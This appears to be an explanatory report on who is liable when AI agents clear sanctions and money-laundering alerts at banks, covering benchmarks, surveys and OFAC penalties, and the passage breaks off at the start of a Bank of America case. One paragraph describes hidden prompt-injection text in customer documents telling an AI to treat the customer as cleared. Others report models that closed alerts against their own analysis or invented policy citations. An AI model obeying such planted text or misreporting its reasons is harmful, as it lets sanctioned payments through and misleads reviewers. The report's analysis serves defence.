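# Who is responsible when an AI system used as a compliance control fails

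## What does it mean for an AI system to be the compliance control?

A compliance control is a step that a firm relies on to prevent or detect a breach of law. Banks have many, such as checking who their customers are, comparing payments with government sanctions lists (which name people, firms and places that the law forbids dealing with), and watching accounts for signs of money laundering. Software has done part of this work for decades, mostly by raising alerts for people to read. Some firms now also give the reading to an AI agent, a system that takes steps and uses tools toward a goal rather than only producing a score. Regulators, courts and scholars have only partly settled who is responsible for the agent's mistakes.

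Suppose a bank's customer sends $40,000 to a man named in the payment message as Andrey Volkanin, and the sanctions list includes an Andrei Volkonin (both names are invented). The bank's screening software flags the similarity, holds the payment and raises an alert. An AI agent opens the alert, finds that the address on the payment differs from the one on the list, classifies the match as false, writes a paragraph of reasons and releases the payment without any employee seeing the alert. But the two names refer to the same man, who has moved house.

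The agent that handled the Volkonin payment was the bank's means of obeying the law. Without the agent, the money would still have been on its way to a man the bank was not allowed to deal with. Most writing about AI and liability concerns a different situation, in which the AI's output is itself the breach, as when a lender's model turns applicants down because of their race or a chatbot misstates a fee. In those cases, removing the AI would also remove the breach.

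When an AI agent is the compliance control, its failure changes how the bank can defend itself. A firm in trouble with a regulator usually points to its controls as proof that it took care. If the control itself failed, the bank has to defend how it chose, tested and monitored the agent. A miss, which is a true match that the control lets through, is also hard to notice. An applicant whom a lending model wrongly refuses may complain, but nobody complains about a payment that went through. In the bank's records, the wrongly closed alert looks just like the thousands that the agent closed correctly.

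### How a payment passes through sanctions screening

The Wolfsberg Group is an association of large international banks that writes guidance on financial crime. Its *Publication of guidance on sanctions screening* presents screening as one part of a wider sanctions programme and as a control with limits. A payment can be mishandled at any of several steps, and the AI may carry out one or all of them.

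Screening starts with the list data. Governments add and remove names, and the bank has to load each change. Many banks buy a combined list from a data company. For these banks, the guidance stresses the quality and timeliness of the data, according to *Sanctions screening*, a summary by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells such data. If the bank's copy is a day old, a person the government listed yesterday won't trigger an alert, so no reviewer will see the case.

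The next step is name matching. People spell and transliterate names in many ways, so exact comparison would miss too many matches. The software instead scores how similar two names are. A simple method counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one into the other. "Andrey Volkanin" is two changes away from "Andrei Volkonin", which has 15 characters with the space, so the similarity is 1 − 2/15, or about 87%. A bank with its threshold at 85% gets an alert, while a bank with its threshold at 90% lets the payment through. Commercial products use more sophisticated measures, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and lowering it reduces missed matches but increases false alarms.

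Above the threshold, the software holds the payment and opens an alert. The alert records only a resemblance. A WealthBriefingAsia commentary on the Wolfsberg guidance pointed out that an alert is not in itself an indication of sanctions risk. At the first review, an analyst compares other details the bank has, such as date of birth, nationality and address, and either closes the alert as false or escalates it. Compliance staff call closing alerts this way "alert clearing", which was the agent's job in the Volkonin case.

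Escalation sends doubtful alerts to a more senior reviewer, who may ask the customer or the other bank for more information. The law firm Harneys, summarising the guidance, says a firm should have a responsible person with suitable skills and an internal route for escalating actual matches. Both depend on a sound first review, because the responsible person never hears of an alert that the first reviewer, human or AI, has already closed.

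Finally, if the match is true, the bank freezes or rejects the payment and reports it to the sanctions authority. Otherwise it releases the payment, and the money is hard to get back. The bank can later run a lookback, screening old payments again to find any that should not have passed, but by then the breach has happened.

Money-laundering monitoring works in much the same way. Software raises an alert, a reviewer investigates, and the case is closed or reported to the authorities. But the software looks for patterns, such as a run of cash deposits each just under a reporting limit, and there is no list to check the answer against, so a miss is harder to prove. In audit, an AI tool may mark the entries in a client's ledger that deserve attention, which leaves the unmarked entries with little or no human scrutiny. The auditor also has its own professional duty, and investors who have never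 met the auditor rely on its opinion.

### The three lines of defence

Banks usually divide control work into three lines of defence. The first is the business staff who deal with customers and payments, the second is an independent compliance function, and the third is internal audit, which tests the work of the other two. The New York City Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Financial Services* (2024) describes compliance officers as "essential gatekeepers". It defines them as independent of line management, the sales force and anyone else who brings in revenue, and as having the standing to give an objective assessment.

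An AI agent fits awkwardly into this scheme. If the compliance department chose the agent, wrote its instructions and runs it from day to day, compliance is checking its own work, and only internal audit is left to challenge it. The bank might also have a second agent review a sample of the alerts that the first one closed. If both run on the same underlying model, and that model tends to treat a new address as proof of a different person, the second agent may repeat the first one's mistakes. The three lines divided the work among people with different bosses and different incentives, which copies of a model don't have.

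### Four degrees of delegation

How much the bank has delegated to the agent matters as much as the agent's place in the compliance process. The bank could have handled the Volkonin alert under any of four arrangements.

| Degree | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts | Collects the records and writes a summary | An analyst reads the file and decides |
| AI recommends | Proposes to close the alert and gives reasons | An analyst must approve before the payment moves (human in the loop) |
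| AI decides with people watching | Closes the alert and releases the payment | Staff watch the system at work and can step in, but do not approve each release (human on the loop) |
| AI decides alone | Closes the alert and releases the payment | Nobody watches at the time, though someone may look at totals or samples later |

Firms are moving down this table. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in financial services, published *The Mills Review* in July 2026. The review describes a shift from systems that recommend actions to systems "empowered and trained to take them". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads it as setting out a spectrum, from AI that assists people to AI that eventually acts within agreed boundaries.

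Vendors disagree about whether alert clearing should go that far. In FinTech Global's *Who is the owner of compliance decisions in automated systems?*, a set of interviews, Janet Bastiman of Napier AI says a human must decide whether to discount, escalate or report an alert. Andrew Davies of ComplyAdvantage would have agents clear the low-risk false positives, which he puts at up to 85% of an analyst's manual workload, and he calls this "a defensive necessity" now that payments are instant. Both have products to sell, and the 85% is a vendor's figure. Their positions are also closer than they sound, because Bastiman would accept automatic discounting under a rule that people had reviewed beforehand. They still differ on whether a person who approves a rule has decided every alert that falls under it.

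Scott Nice of Label, another interviewee, thinks the phrase "system decision" is misleading because systems execute rules that people configured, so somebody always approved the logic and accepted the remaining risk. This seems right for a matching threshold, since somebody chose 85% over 90%. It is less convincing for an agent built on a language model. Somebody at the bank approved the agent's use and its instructions, but nobody approved its inference that a new address means a different person.

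### How far firms have gone

The best evidence for Britain is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the FCA. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included questions about agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents. The same share used them for decision support, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Firms could report more than one kind.

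For compliance controls, the 46% is probably more informative than the seemingly reassuring 2%. An agent that closes every alert below a set risk score is executing actions within predefined rules, and a bank could honestly report it under that heading even though no person approves any single closure. The survey also counts firms rather than decisions, so a bank whose one agent closes a million alerts a year appears in it once. However, agents remain rare in sensitive work such as placing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. For each of these tasks, at most 9% of respondents used agents or planned to within a year. Releasing a held payment is a closely related task.

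DIGIT also reports that 94% of the firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. When the AI makes the decisions and people watch it, monitoring is all that the people do.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) draws on a global survey of 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms and 130 regulators, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. In money-laundering and customer-identity checks, 52% of the firms were using or trying AI. Of these, 82 had deployed it fully and 93 were piloting or developing it. Adoption of AI agents of any kind was also 52%, though more than half of that was still at the pilot stage. The two figures match by coincidence and should not be combined, because a firm that scores transactions with a traditional statistical model and uses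 an agent to write code may count in both. Participation was voluntary and the sample leans toward smaller firms, so keen adopters may be over-represented.

Other counts are much higher. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those had given them autonomy. Much of the gap between these figures and the British 2% may come from the word "autonomy", which could easily cover the bounded execution that 46% of the British firms reported. The journalist Ruth Prickett reports that a survey of compliance teams by Moody's, which sells compliance data and software, found more than half using or piloting AI, with some developing agents. None of these surveys measures how many banks let an agent close sanctions alerts on its own.

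### Kinds of responsibility, and who might bear them

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things once the Volkonin payment comes to light. The bank may be liable to the state, for the forbidden payment or for inadequate controls. The penalty can be a fine or, in money-laundering cases, even loss of its licence. Liability under sanctions law can be strict, meaning that it does not depend on anyone's knowledge or carelessness.

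Separately, an individual may have failed in a duty to a regulator. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said in Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that the FCA would apply its existing rules to agentic AI, including the senior managers regime, which makes named executives accountable for defined parts of a firm. US bank supervisors can penalise directors, officers and employees in egregious cases. The New York City Bar Association explains that they can also act against outside contractors, including accountants, who knowingly or recklessly take part in certain violations.

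Civil liability determines who must compensate for a loss. The bank might sue the company that sold it the agent, or shareholders might sue the directors. When several parties contributed to a loss, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance distinguishes shared liability, under which each party pays only for its own part of the harm, from joint liability, under which any one of them may have to pay for all of it. If a court finds a bank 60% and a vendor 40% to blame for a $10 million loss, the vendor owes $4 million under shared liability, but the claimant can demand the full $10 million from it under joint liability. The difference matters a good deal if the bank has failed and cannot pay its share.

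Moral blame does not exactly follow any of these distinctions. A bank can owe a penalty even if everyone in it behaved well. An executive who cut the review team to save money, and trusted the agent to do the missing work, may deserve blame even if no statute makes them liable.

Responsibility could fall on the firm, the officers who ran or approved the control, the board that oversaw them, the vendor that supplied the agent, the developer of the model inside it, or the auditor who found the controls sound. The vendor and developer are often different companies. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms ran internal workflows on external foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt), so a bank may depend on a developer it has no contract with.

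*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) uses the Bank of England and FCA survey to show that outside suppliers now provide 53% of the AI systems that firms rate as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. UK rules still hold the regulated firm responsible for its own due diligence and risk management, so a bank can be answerable for a control that it does not understand.

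Views on who should be responsible when AI causes harm differ according to who would have to pay. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked who should be primarily accountable, 38% of regulators named the regulated firm, but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of vendors did. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide accountability case by case, typically by contract. Only 8% of financial firms, 5% of vendors and 3% of regulators wanted vendors to be directly liable. These are preferences, but holding the regulated firm accountable is also the long-standing rule in financial regulation. A bank that wants its vendor to share the cost will generally have to seek the money afterwards, under the contract or through product liability.

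## How do AI compliance controls fail, and how do they compare with people?

A bank that wants its vendor to pay for the Volkonin mistake has to show what caused it. The agent may have misread the name, the bank's list may have been out of date, or the vendor may have changed the model a week earlier. Each would leave the same record of a closed alert and a released payment.

### Names, lists and data feeds

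A British bank's screening raised no alert when the bank opened an account for a sanctioned person, according to *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), a notice from OFSI, the UK Treasury's sanctions office. The person's passport transliterated a Russian name differently from the government's sanctions list.

That bank used conventional screening software. Language models recognise far more spellings, but they also miss some matches. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) showed models two names for one person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, and asked whether they matched. When asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recognised 35.1% of the matching pairs with the names in Latin letters, but only 8.5% with the names in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi and Hindi. It correctly rejected nearly all the pairs that belonged to different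 people in both scripts, so almost all its errors were wrong answers of "different person", the answer that closes a sanctions alert.

The pairs were harder than ordinary spelling variants, and much of the problem could be fixed. Adding a constant to the model's score made it more likely to answer yes. On a held-out set of Devanagari pairs, this raised its average accuracy across matching and non-matching pairs from 52.5% to 87.9%. But a bank would make that correction only if it had tested names in that script.

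List data can be incomplete even when the bank has the missing information. In the British case, the bank had downloaded a commercial list of politically exposed persons (people whose public positions make bribery a particular risk). The passport spelling was in that list but not in the one the bank used for sanctions.

A data feed can also break. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, planned to test models against the UK, EU and US sanctions lists. The US download server was unreachable on the chosen day, so Huyut left that list out and reported the omission. A bank's overnight update can fail for the same reason, and unless the program raises an error, the bank will keep screening against the old list.

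### Reasons, documents and updates

An agent that clears alerts usually also writes the reasons, and it can invent them. In the Volkonin case, it might cite a bank policy that a new address proves a different identity when no such policy exists. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, measured this on synthetic money-laundering alerts. When a language model worked without retrieving documents, 38% of its evidence citations were invalid, and its rate of invented policy claims was 14%. When the researchers supplied relevant documents and had software reject any citation to a document the model had not received, invalid citations fell to 4% and invented policy claims to 5%. Adding a check that altered the facts of a case to see whether the decision and reasons changed accordingly brought both down to 2%.

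A model's explanation can also be right when its decision is wrong. qwen3.8-flash-next, one of the models Huyut tested, wrongly cleared 24 listed people. In 17 of those cases, its assessment of the name and date warranted escalation, but it closed the alert anyway. A reviewer who read only the explanation would have found no error in it.

Customers supply many of the documents an agent reads, so a customer can try to give the agent instructions through them. A proof of address might contain white text on a white background telling any AI reader to treat the customer as cleared. *PhantomLint* (2025) compares such documents to adversarial examples, inputs that look unchanged to a person but can dramatically alter a model's output. The nearest evidence of real use comes from recruitment, though a money launderer has at least as much reason to try this as a job applicant. *Measuring Real-World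 Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes hidden text in real résumé files, including copied job requirements and a certification credential.

Even a well-tested agent may change after the test. Many firms reach a model over the internet through its provider, who can alter it without changing its name or address. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 such connections to 10 providers every hour for more than four months, and concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive. The effects can be large. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests, and a fall in the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly, from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. The model named in a bank's compliance documents may therefore not be the one that handled a payment, a gap that *Silent Updates* (2026) identifies.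 This makes it harder for the bank to prove later that it took care.

Performance can also fall when nothing in the system changes, because offenders adapt. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes this problem at OCBC, a Singapore bank that looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. A fixed rule might flag any customer who pays more than a set number of new payees within a set number of days, but staff have to recalibrate it by hand when the mules change their behaviour. A machine-learning model can be retrained, but it learns mainly from mules the bank has already caught. *RiskTagger* (2025) gives an example of a gap that launderers could exploit. An AI agent gave too little weight to small transfers, so it rated some cryptocurrency accounts as no risk even though they had dealt directly with accounts linked to the theft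 from the exchange Bybit.

### How well language models match names

*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), by two members of the Federal Reserve Board's staff, compared language models with fuzzy matching, the similarity scoring that screening software already does. The researchers paired each of 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists with an exact copy, an unrelated entry, a close variant that should match and a close variant that should not. "Havin Bank Ltd" should match "Havin Bank Limited", for example, but not "Haven Banking Co." GPT-4o helped write the close variants, which the researchers reviewed. They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of the Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova families, and each model made 2,756 comparisons.

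On average across realistic matching thresholds, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true matches. The smaller models found as many matches and cut false positives by 80%.

But the larger models took 0.45 seconds per comparison on average, while the fuzzy methods completed 400 comparisons in about 7 milliseconds. If a payment resembled 20 list entries, checking them one after another with a larger model would delay it by nine seconds. Allen and Hatfield did not estimate what the models would cost, but they expect cost, delay and providers' limits on requests to prevent banks from using a language model to check every payment. They propose using fuzzy matching for the easy cases and a language model only when the similarity score falls between 45 and 98. This cut the larger models' running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy.

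The test covered no personal names, and all ten countries in it use the Latin alphabet, so it provides little evidence about the Volkonin problem. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) covers both people and other scripts. Its dataset has 755,540 pairs of records from OpenSanctions, a database that combines sanctions lists with other public registers. Analysts judged about two-thirds of the pairs, and the other labels followed automatically from those judgements. The researchers ran each matcher on a sample of the pairs.

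They ranked the matchers by F1, which combines precision (the share of declared matches that are correct) with recall (the share of true matches found). The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Matcher | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher | 84.5% | 99.4% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 95.5% |

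The rule-based matcher had the lowest F1 of the three but missed the fewest true matches. Its miss rate was 0.6%, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o and about 8% for Claude Opus 4.5, the newer of the two language models. The language models scored higher because they raised far fewer false alarms, which saves a bank a great deal of work but doesn't reduce the risk of paying someone on the list. F1 scores are also inflated on this dataset because most pairs are true matches, so a matcher that answered "match" every time would score 87%.

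The two studies seem to disagree about whether language models find more true matches, probably because they set different thresholds for the older method, fuzzy matching. OpenSanctions set its threshold low, to catch nearly everything and leave the false alarms to analysts. Allen and Hatfield used thresholds of 80 to 95, where fuzzy matching misses true matches. A bank that switches to a language model after reading only that "AI beats fuzzy matching" could therefore miss more true matches than before if its old threshold was low.

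Vendors' figures need particular care. In *How we built a sanctions screening API*, Verifex advertises a score of 100% against what it calls the Federal Reserve's best result, 98.95% with GPT-4o. But the 98.95% matches the figure from Smith and colleagues, and the Federal Reserve study reported no results for GPT-4o.

### How well they clear alerts

Clearing an alert also means applying the bank's policy to the rest of the file. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, tested this with 12,200 synthetic customers. Of these, 1,200 represented people on the UK and EU lists, many with altered spellings or small errors in their dates of birth. A fuzzy name search raised the alerts, and three open models decided each one under a 291-word policy that let them close an alert only if the dates of birth clearly conflicted or the names were really different. Swapping the day and month, for example, did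 not count as a conflict. For comparison, a simple rule applied the date part of the policy and escalated everything else.

The rule escalated 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 screened, while the models escalated between 0.6 and 16.9. The models also wrongly cleared 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people who had triggered an alert. All three models passed a safety test that Huyut had set in advance, which required the data to rule out a miss rate more than 2 percentage points above the rule's. Huyut then discovered that 21 of the listed customers had dates that conflicted with the list by mistake, so the rule had been right to clear them. Without these customers, the rule missed nobody and none of the models passed.

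The fuzzy search, which ran before any model saw an alert, failed to flag 83 of the 1,200 listed people, while each model wrongly cleared 17 to 24. The search found only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. A bank that replaced its analysts with a perfect agent would still have missed all 83, because the agent would have reviewed only the alerts the search produced.

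These were mid-sized models with their reasoning features turned off, and stronger ones may do better. But good benchmark results don't necessarily carry over to a firm's own cases. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 11,846 real name-screening cases from TikTok Pay, a payment service whose owner, ByteDance, employed most of the researchers. GPT-4o found 99.1% of true matches in the OpenSanctions test, but only 70.5% in these cases when it had no task-specific guidance. It also wrongly flagged about a third of the innocent customers.

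Human guidance helped a lot. An agent built on GPT-4o that could ask compliance staff up to 1,000 questions found 89.1% of the true matches. With no limit, it asked 3,121 questions and found 94.3%, but still missed 9 of the 156 true matches. The company reports that handling time fell from 12 minutes a case to about 25 seconds.

### How well they handle money-laundering alerts

Money-laundering alerts are harder, and the trade-off between misses and false alarms is larger. Torres and colleagues used simulated data, mainly a public set of 20,000 alerts modelled on the records of the bank Spar Nord. A simple threshold rule found 78% of the suspicious alerts, but only 18% of the alerts it escalated were suspicious. A language model alone found 60%, and 31% of its escalations were correct. With retrieved documents and the checks on altered facts, the model found 75%, and 53% of its escalations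 were correct. This was the best overall result in the study, though it missed slightly more suspicious alerts than the threshold rule.

Banks accepted similar trade-offs before language models. The 2025 review *Tracking financial crime through code and law* cites a 2020 test at the Norwegian bank DNB in which a machine-learning model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases.

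OCBC, a bank, replaced fixed rules with a machine-learning model that picks out likely money mules and a language model that explains each alert to an analyst. Zhang and colleagues, all OCBC employees, report that in live use the share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirmed rose from 61% to 89%, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. If those shares held for every alert, confirmed cases rose from about 130 a month to about 270. This is good evidence that the new system finds more mules than the old one, but it doesn't show how many the new system misses. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts have time to investigate about 100 of them.

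### What is known about human analysts

Most alerts are false, though the share varies with the system. At TikTok Pay it was 98.7%. Verifex, a vendor, puts it at 90% to 95% for sanctions screening in general. Under OCBC's old rules, analysts did not confirm 39% of the mule alerts they reviewed.

Much less is known about how often analysts miss a true match. A study by He and colleagues lists human experts at 100% accuracy, apparently because the experts' decisions served as the answer key. But experts make mistakes. In the British case, a reviewer discovered that the customer was under sanctions, then wrongly concluded that the UK as well as the EU had lifted them. Experts also disagree. *RiskTagger* had to settle its expert labels by majority vote, and Smith and colleagues warn that some apparent model errors may reflect uncertainty in the analysts' own judgements.

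None of these studies measured analysts' misses against an independent answer. A bank could do so by slipping known matches into the queue and counting how many its staff close as non-matches. Without that test, the bank can't show that an agent is more accurate than its analysts, only that it is faster and cheaper.

### How a 99% score can hide a 16% miss rate

Comparing an AI control with human analysts takes more than their average error rates. If a bank's alerts include 50 true matches, for example, analysts who miss 4% of them miss 2, and those misses have unrelated causes, perhaps a misread date in one file and a tired reviewer in another.

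Now suppose an AI scored 99% on a benchmark of true matches. It missed only the 1 case in 100 that used a particular transliteration pattern, which it always misreads. This bank has many customers from the region where the pattern is common, so the pattern appears in 8 of the 50 live matches. The AI misses all 8, a miss rate of 16%.

In this example, the AI's miss rate equals the pattern's share of the true matches, which was 1% in the benchmark and 16% at the bank. The AI does better than the analysts only where that share is below 4%. A bank cannot tell from the benchmark score whether its own share is below 4%, because the share depends on its customers.

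Repeated payments make the difference larger. If a sanctioned person sends three payments and analysts have an independent 4% chance of missing each one, the chance that all three get through is 0.04³, or about 1 in 16,000. Real analysts share training and see one another's past decisions, so the true chance is higher. But the AI lets through all three, and every later payment under the same spelling. Anyone who discovers the pattern can keep using it until the bank notices.

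Measured errors cluster in this way. Smith and colleagues found that language models' mistakes were concentrated in two kinds of case, one of them names written in different scripts, which made up only 3.83% of all pairs. One of the models in Huyut's test, deepseek-v4.1-flash, missed 1.9% of listed people overall, but 20 of its 21 misses involved small discrepancies in the date of birth, which it treated as conflicts, contrary to the policy. Excluding the faulty records, it missed 3.7% of the people with such a discrepancy and 0.2% of the others. A bank that records birth dates carelessly would have more of these misses than the overall rate suggests.

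Having a second copy of the model check the first would probably catch few of the first copy's mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often copies of the same model made the same mistakes on forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors, ρ, averaged 0.68, where 1 would mean they always failed together. A standard formula treats n correlated judges as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten copies are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent judges.

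A model from another company may not be much more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Forecasting may overstate the problem, since a surprising event can make every forecaster wrong at once. In Huyut's test, the three models mostly failed for different reasons: DeepSeek's model misjudged dates, Gemma often treated variants of a name as different names, and Qwen's model contradicted its own analysis. This suggests that a second model from a different developer could catch some of the first one's misses, but the bank would need to test both on the same cases to see how far their errors overlap.

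The same problem arises between banks. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that decision-makers who share a scoring rule also share its failures, which can leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. If several banks buy the same agent, a man whose name it misreads can open an account at any of them.

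## Who pays when a screening system misses a sanctioned party?

Under US law, each of those banks could owe its own penalty, even if none of its employees made a mistake. Civil liability is strict, so the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that runs and enforces sanctions, can fine a bank without proving knowledge or carelessness. In a criminal case, a prosecutor has to show that the defendant broke the law wilfully.

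A bank breaches sanctions by making the payment, so it can't defend itself by pointing out that its software missed the name. Sanctions law doesn't generally require firms to screen. In *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments* (2019), OFAC "strongly encourages" firms to run a compliance programme suited to their risks, although bank supervisors expect more. If one bank screens its payments with the best agent on the market, another doesn't screen, and each sends $40,000 to Andrei Volkonin, both have committed the same breach.

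The drawback of this rule is that a bank can spend as much on screening as anyone could reasonably ask and still break the law now and then, because no screening system finds everyone. The main argument for it is that a rule based on knowledge would reward ignorance. A bank whose AI agent closes alerts that no employee reads knows less about its payees than a bank with many analysts, so a knowledge-based rule would make it less likely to be held liable.

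OFAC considers how careful a bank was when deciding how to respond. It can close the case without action, send a cautionary letter, issue a formal finding of violation without a fine, or impose a civil penalty. Many cases end in a settlement, which is not a final ruling that the firm broke the law, so OFAC's announcements refer to "apparent violations". Firms still study these announcements closely. OFAC recommended that all organisations review its enforcement actions and reassess their own compliance, according to *Compliance lessons in recent Office of Foreign Assets Control enforcement* (2021). But no judge has tested the reasoning in a settlement, so settlements are better evidence of what OFAC wants than of what a court would decide.

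### How OFAC calculates a penalty

OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* set out the method and are available in full in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. OFAC starts from a base penalty that depends on whether the case was egregious and whether the firm disclosed it voluntarily. Most sanctions programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which sets a maximum civil penalty per violation of $377,700 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. The four possible base penalties for the $40,000 Volkonin payment are as follows.

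| | The bank disclosed it voluntarily | OFAC found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the value of the payment: $20,000 | An amount from a fixed schedule: $50,000 |
| Egregious | Half the statutory maximum: $188,850 | The statutory maximum: $377,700 |

The schedule amount rises in steps from $1,000 for a transaction of less than $1,000 to $200,000 for one of between $100,000 and $200,000, with a cap of $377,700 above that. Small payments can draw larger penalties in proportion to their value. The schedule amount for a $2,000 payment is $10,000, so if Volkonin had received his $40,000 in 20 instalments of $2,000, the base penalty in a case that was neither egregious nor disclosed would be $200,000 instead of $50,000. An agent that misread his name in the first instalment would probably misread it in the rest.

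OFAC's director or deputy director decides whether a case is egregious. Under the Guidelines, they give most weight to whether the firm acted wilfully or recklessly and whether its managers knew, or had reason to know, what was happening. They also consider the harm to the sanctions programme and the size and sophistication of the firm. Recklessness includes a failure to "exercise a minimal degree of caution or care", and OFAC asks whether there were warning signs. A bank that tested its AI agent and had no reason to doubt it is therefore in a much better position than one that ignored complaints from its own analysts.

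OFAC then raises or lowers the base penalty. It generally cuts it by 25% to 40% for substantial cooperation by a firm that did not disclose voluntarily, and by up to 25% for a first violation. It also considers the firm's compliance programme at the time, the fixes it made afterwards, the violations' share of its business, and whether they came just after a change to the sanctions list. A bank that missed a name added the previous evening can therefore hope for more leniency than one that missed a name added two years earlier, though both are liable.

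A disclosure counts as voluntary only if the firm reports the violation before, or at the same time as, any government agency discovers it or a "substantially similar" one. Answering a subpoena doesn't count. Nor does reporting a payment that another bank has already blocked and was required to report, even if the disclosing bank didn't know about the other bank's report. According to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026), OFAC opened an online portal for disclosures in February 2026, and a week later FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, opened a page for whistleblowers, who can earn money for tips about sanctions violations. If a bank takes months to decide whether to report its agent's mistakes, an employee may report them first.

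### TradeStation's untested controls

TradeStation Securities, an online brokerage in Florida, agreed in March 2026 to pay $1,110,661. Over almost a year, customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea had used its mobile app to make 481 trades worth $4,442,645. OFAC (2026) traced the trades to a series of small technical errors that nobody noticed.

TradeStation checked its customers against the sanctions list every day. The fault was in its geo-blocking, which uses IP addresses to refuse connections from sanctioned territories. A firewall blocked addresses in those territories, and a tool from another supplier checked the address again when the customer logged in.

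In April 2018 TradeStation introduced new software for its mobile platform. From then on, the login tool read the address of TradeStation's own server in the United States instead of the customer's, so every mobile customer appeared to be in the United States. The firewall still worked and made up for the broken login tool for three years. But on June 21, 2021, an employee switched the firewall off to install an update and forgot to switch it back on. It stayed off until June 2022.

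TradeStation had built an automated tool to find such faults by imitating connections from sanctioned territories. But its internet and cloud providers were blocking these attempts before they reached the company's systems, so the tool wasn't testing TradeStation's controls. It also covered only the servers on the company's premises, not the mobile platform. TradeStation dropped the tool in November 2021 and didn't replace it.

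The company also subscribed to a service that sent its compliance staff a daily message about attempts that the geo-blocking had stopped. In September 2021 an employee learned that the subscription was about to expire, but neither renewed it nor told the compliance department. The messages stopped, and the compliance staff did nothing about it for more than eight months. Perhaps they assumed there were no blocked attempts to report, since they wouldn't have received a message in that case either.

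OFAC classed the case as voluntarily disclosed and not egregious. The base penalty was therefore $2,221,322, half the value of the trades, and OFAC halved it after weighing the other factors. The mitigating factors were that TradeStation had repaired its controls promptly, cooperated well, and earned less than $2,000 from the trades, which were a small percentage of its business. The aggravating factors were the harm to the sanctions programmes, the company's sophistication, and above all its failure to test its controls. OFAC had sent TradeStation a cautionary letter earlier in 2021 about other faults in its geo-blocking, so the company had good reason to check that the controls worked.

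Whether the case was classified as egregious made far more difference than these adjustments. The average trade was worth about $9,236, for which the schedule amount is $10,000. If all 481 trades had been that size and TradeStation had not disclosed them, the base penalty in a non-egregious case would have been $4.81 million. In an egregious case, it would have been at least $181.7 million without disclosure (481 × $377,700) and half that with disclosure.

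OFAC found that TradeStation had failed to exercise a minimal degree of caution or care, which is the wording of the recklessness test, but still held that the case was not egregious. So a year without effective testing, even after a warning, does not automatically put a firm in the most expensive category. TradeStation's managers apparently didn't know the controls were off, and the company acted quickly once it found out.

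The release ends by warning against a "set it and forget it" approach to compliance software. It recommends checking that controls work properly after any outage, including planned maintenance and upgrades. *OFAC Settlement Highlights Importance of Testing and Auditing Sanctions Compliance Controls*, by two lawyers (Lew and Hutchison, 2026), suggests that compliance departments also keep a list of the alerts they expect to receive, so that someone notices when one fails to arrive, a step that would have cost TradeStation almost nothing.

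### Bank of America's four failures

Bank of America settled with OFAC in October 2026 for $11,662,930, for 475 apparent violations worth about $14.8 million. The settlement was a small part of the more than $1.21 billion in penalties the U.S. Treasury announced against the bank, nearly all for failures in money-laundering controls. The sanctions case had four separate causes, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026), a summary on a website about sanctions enforcement.

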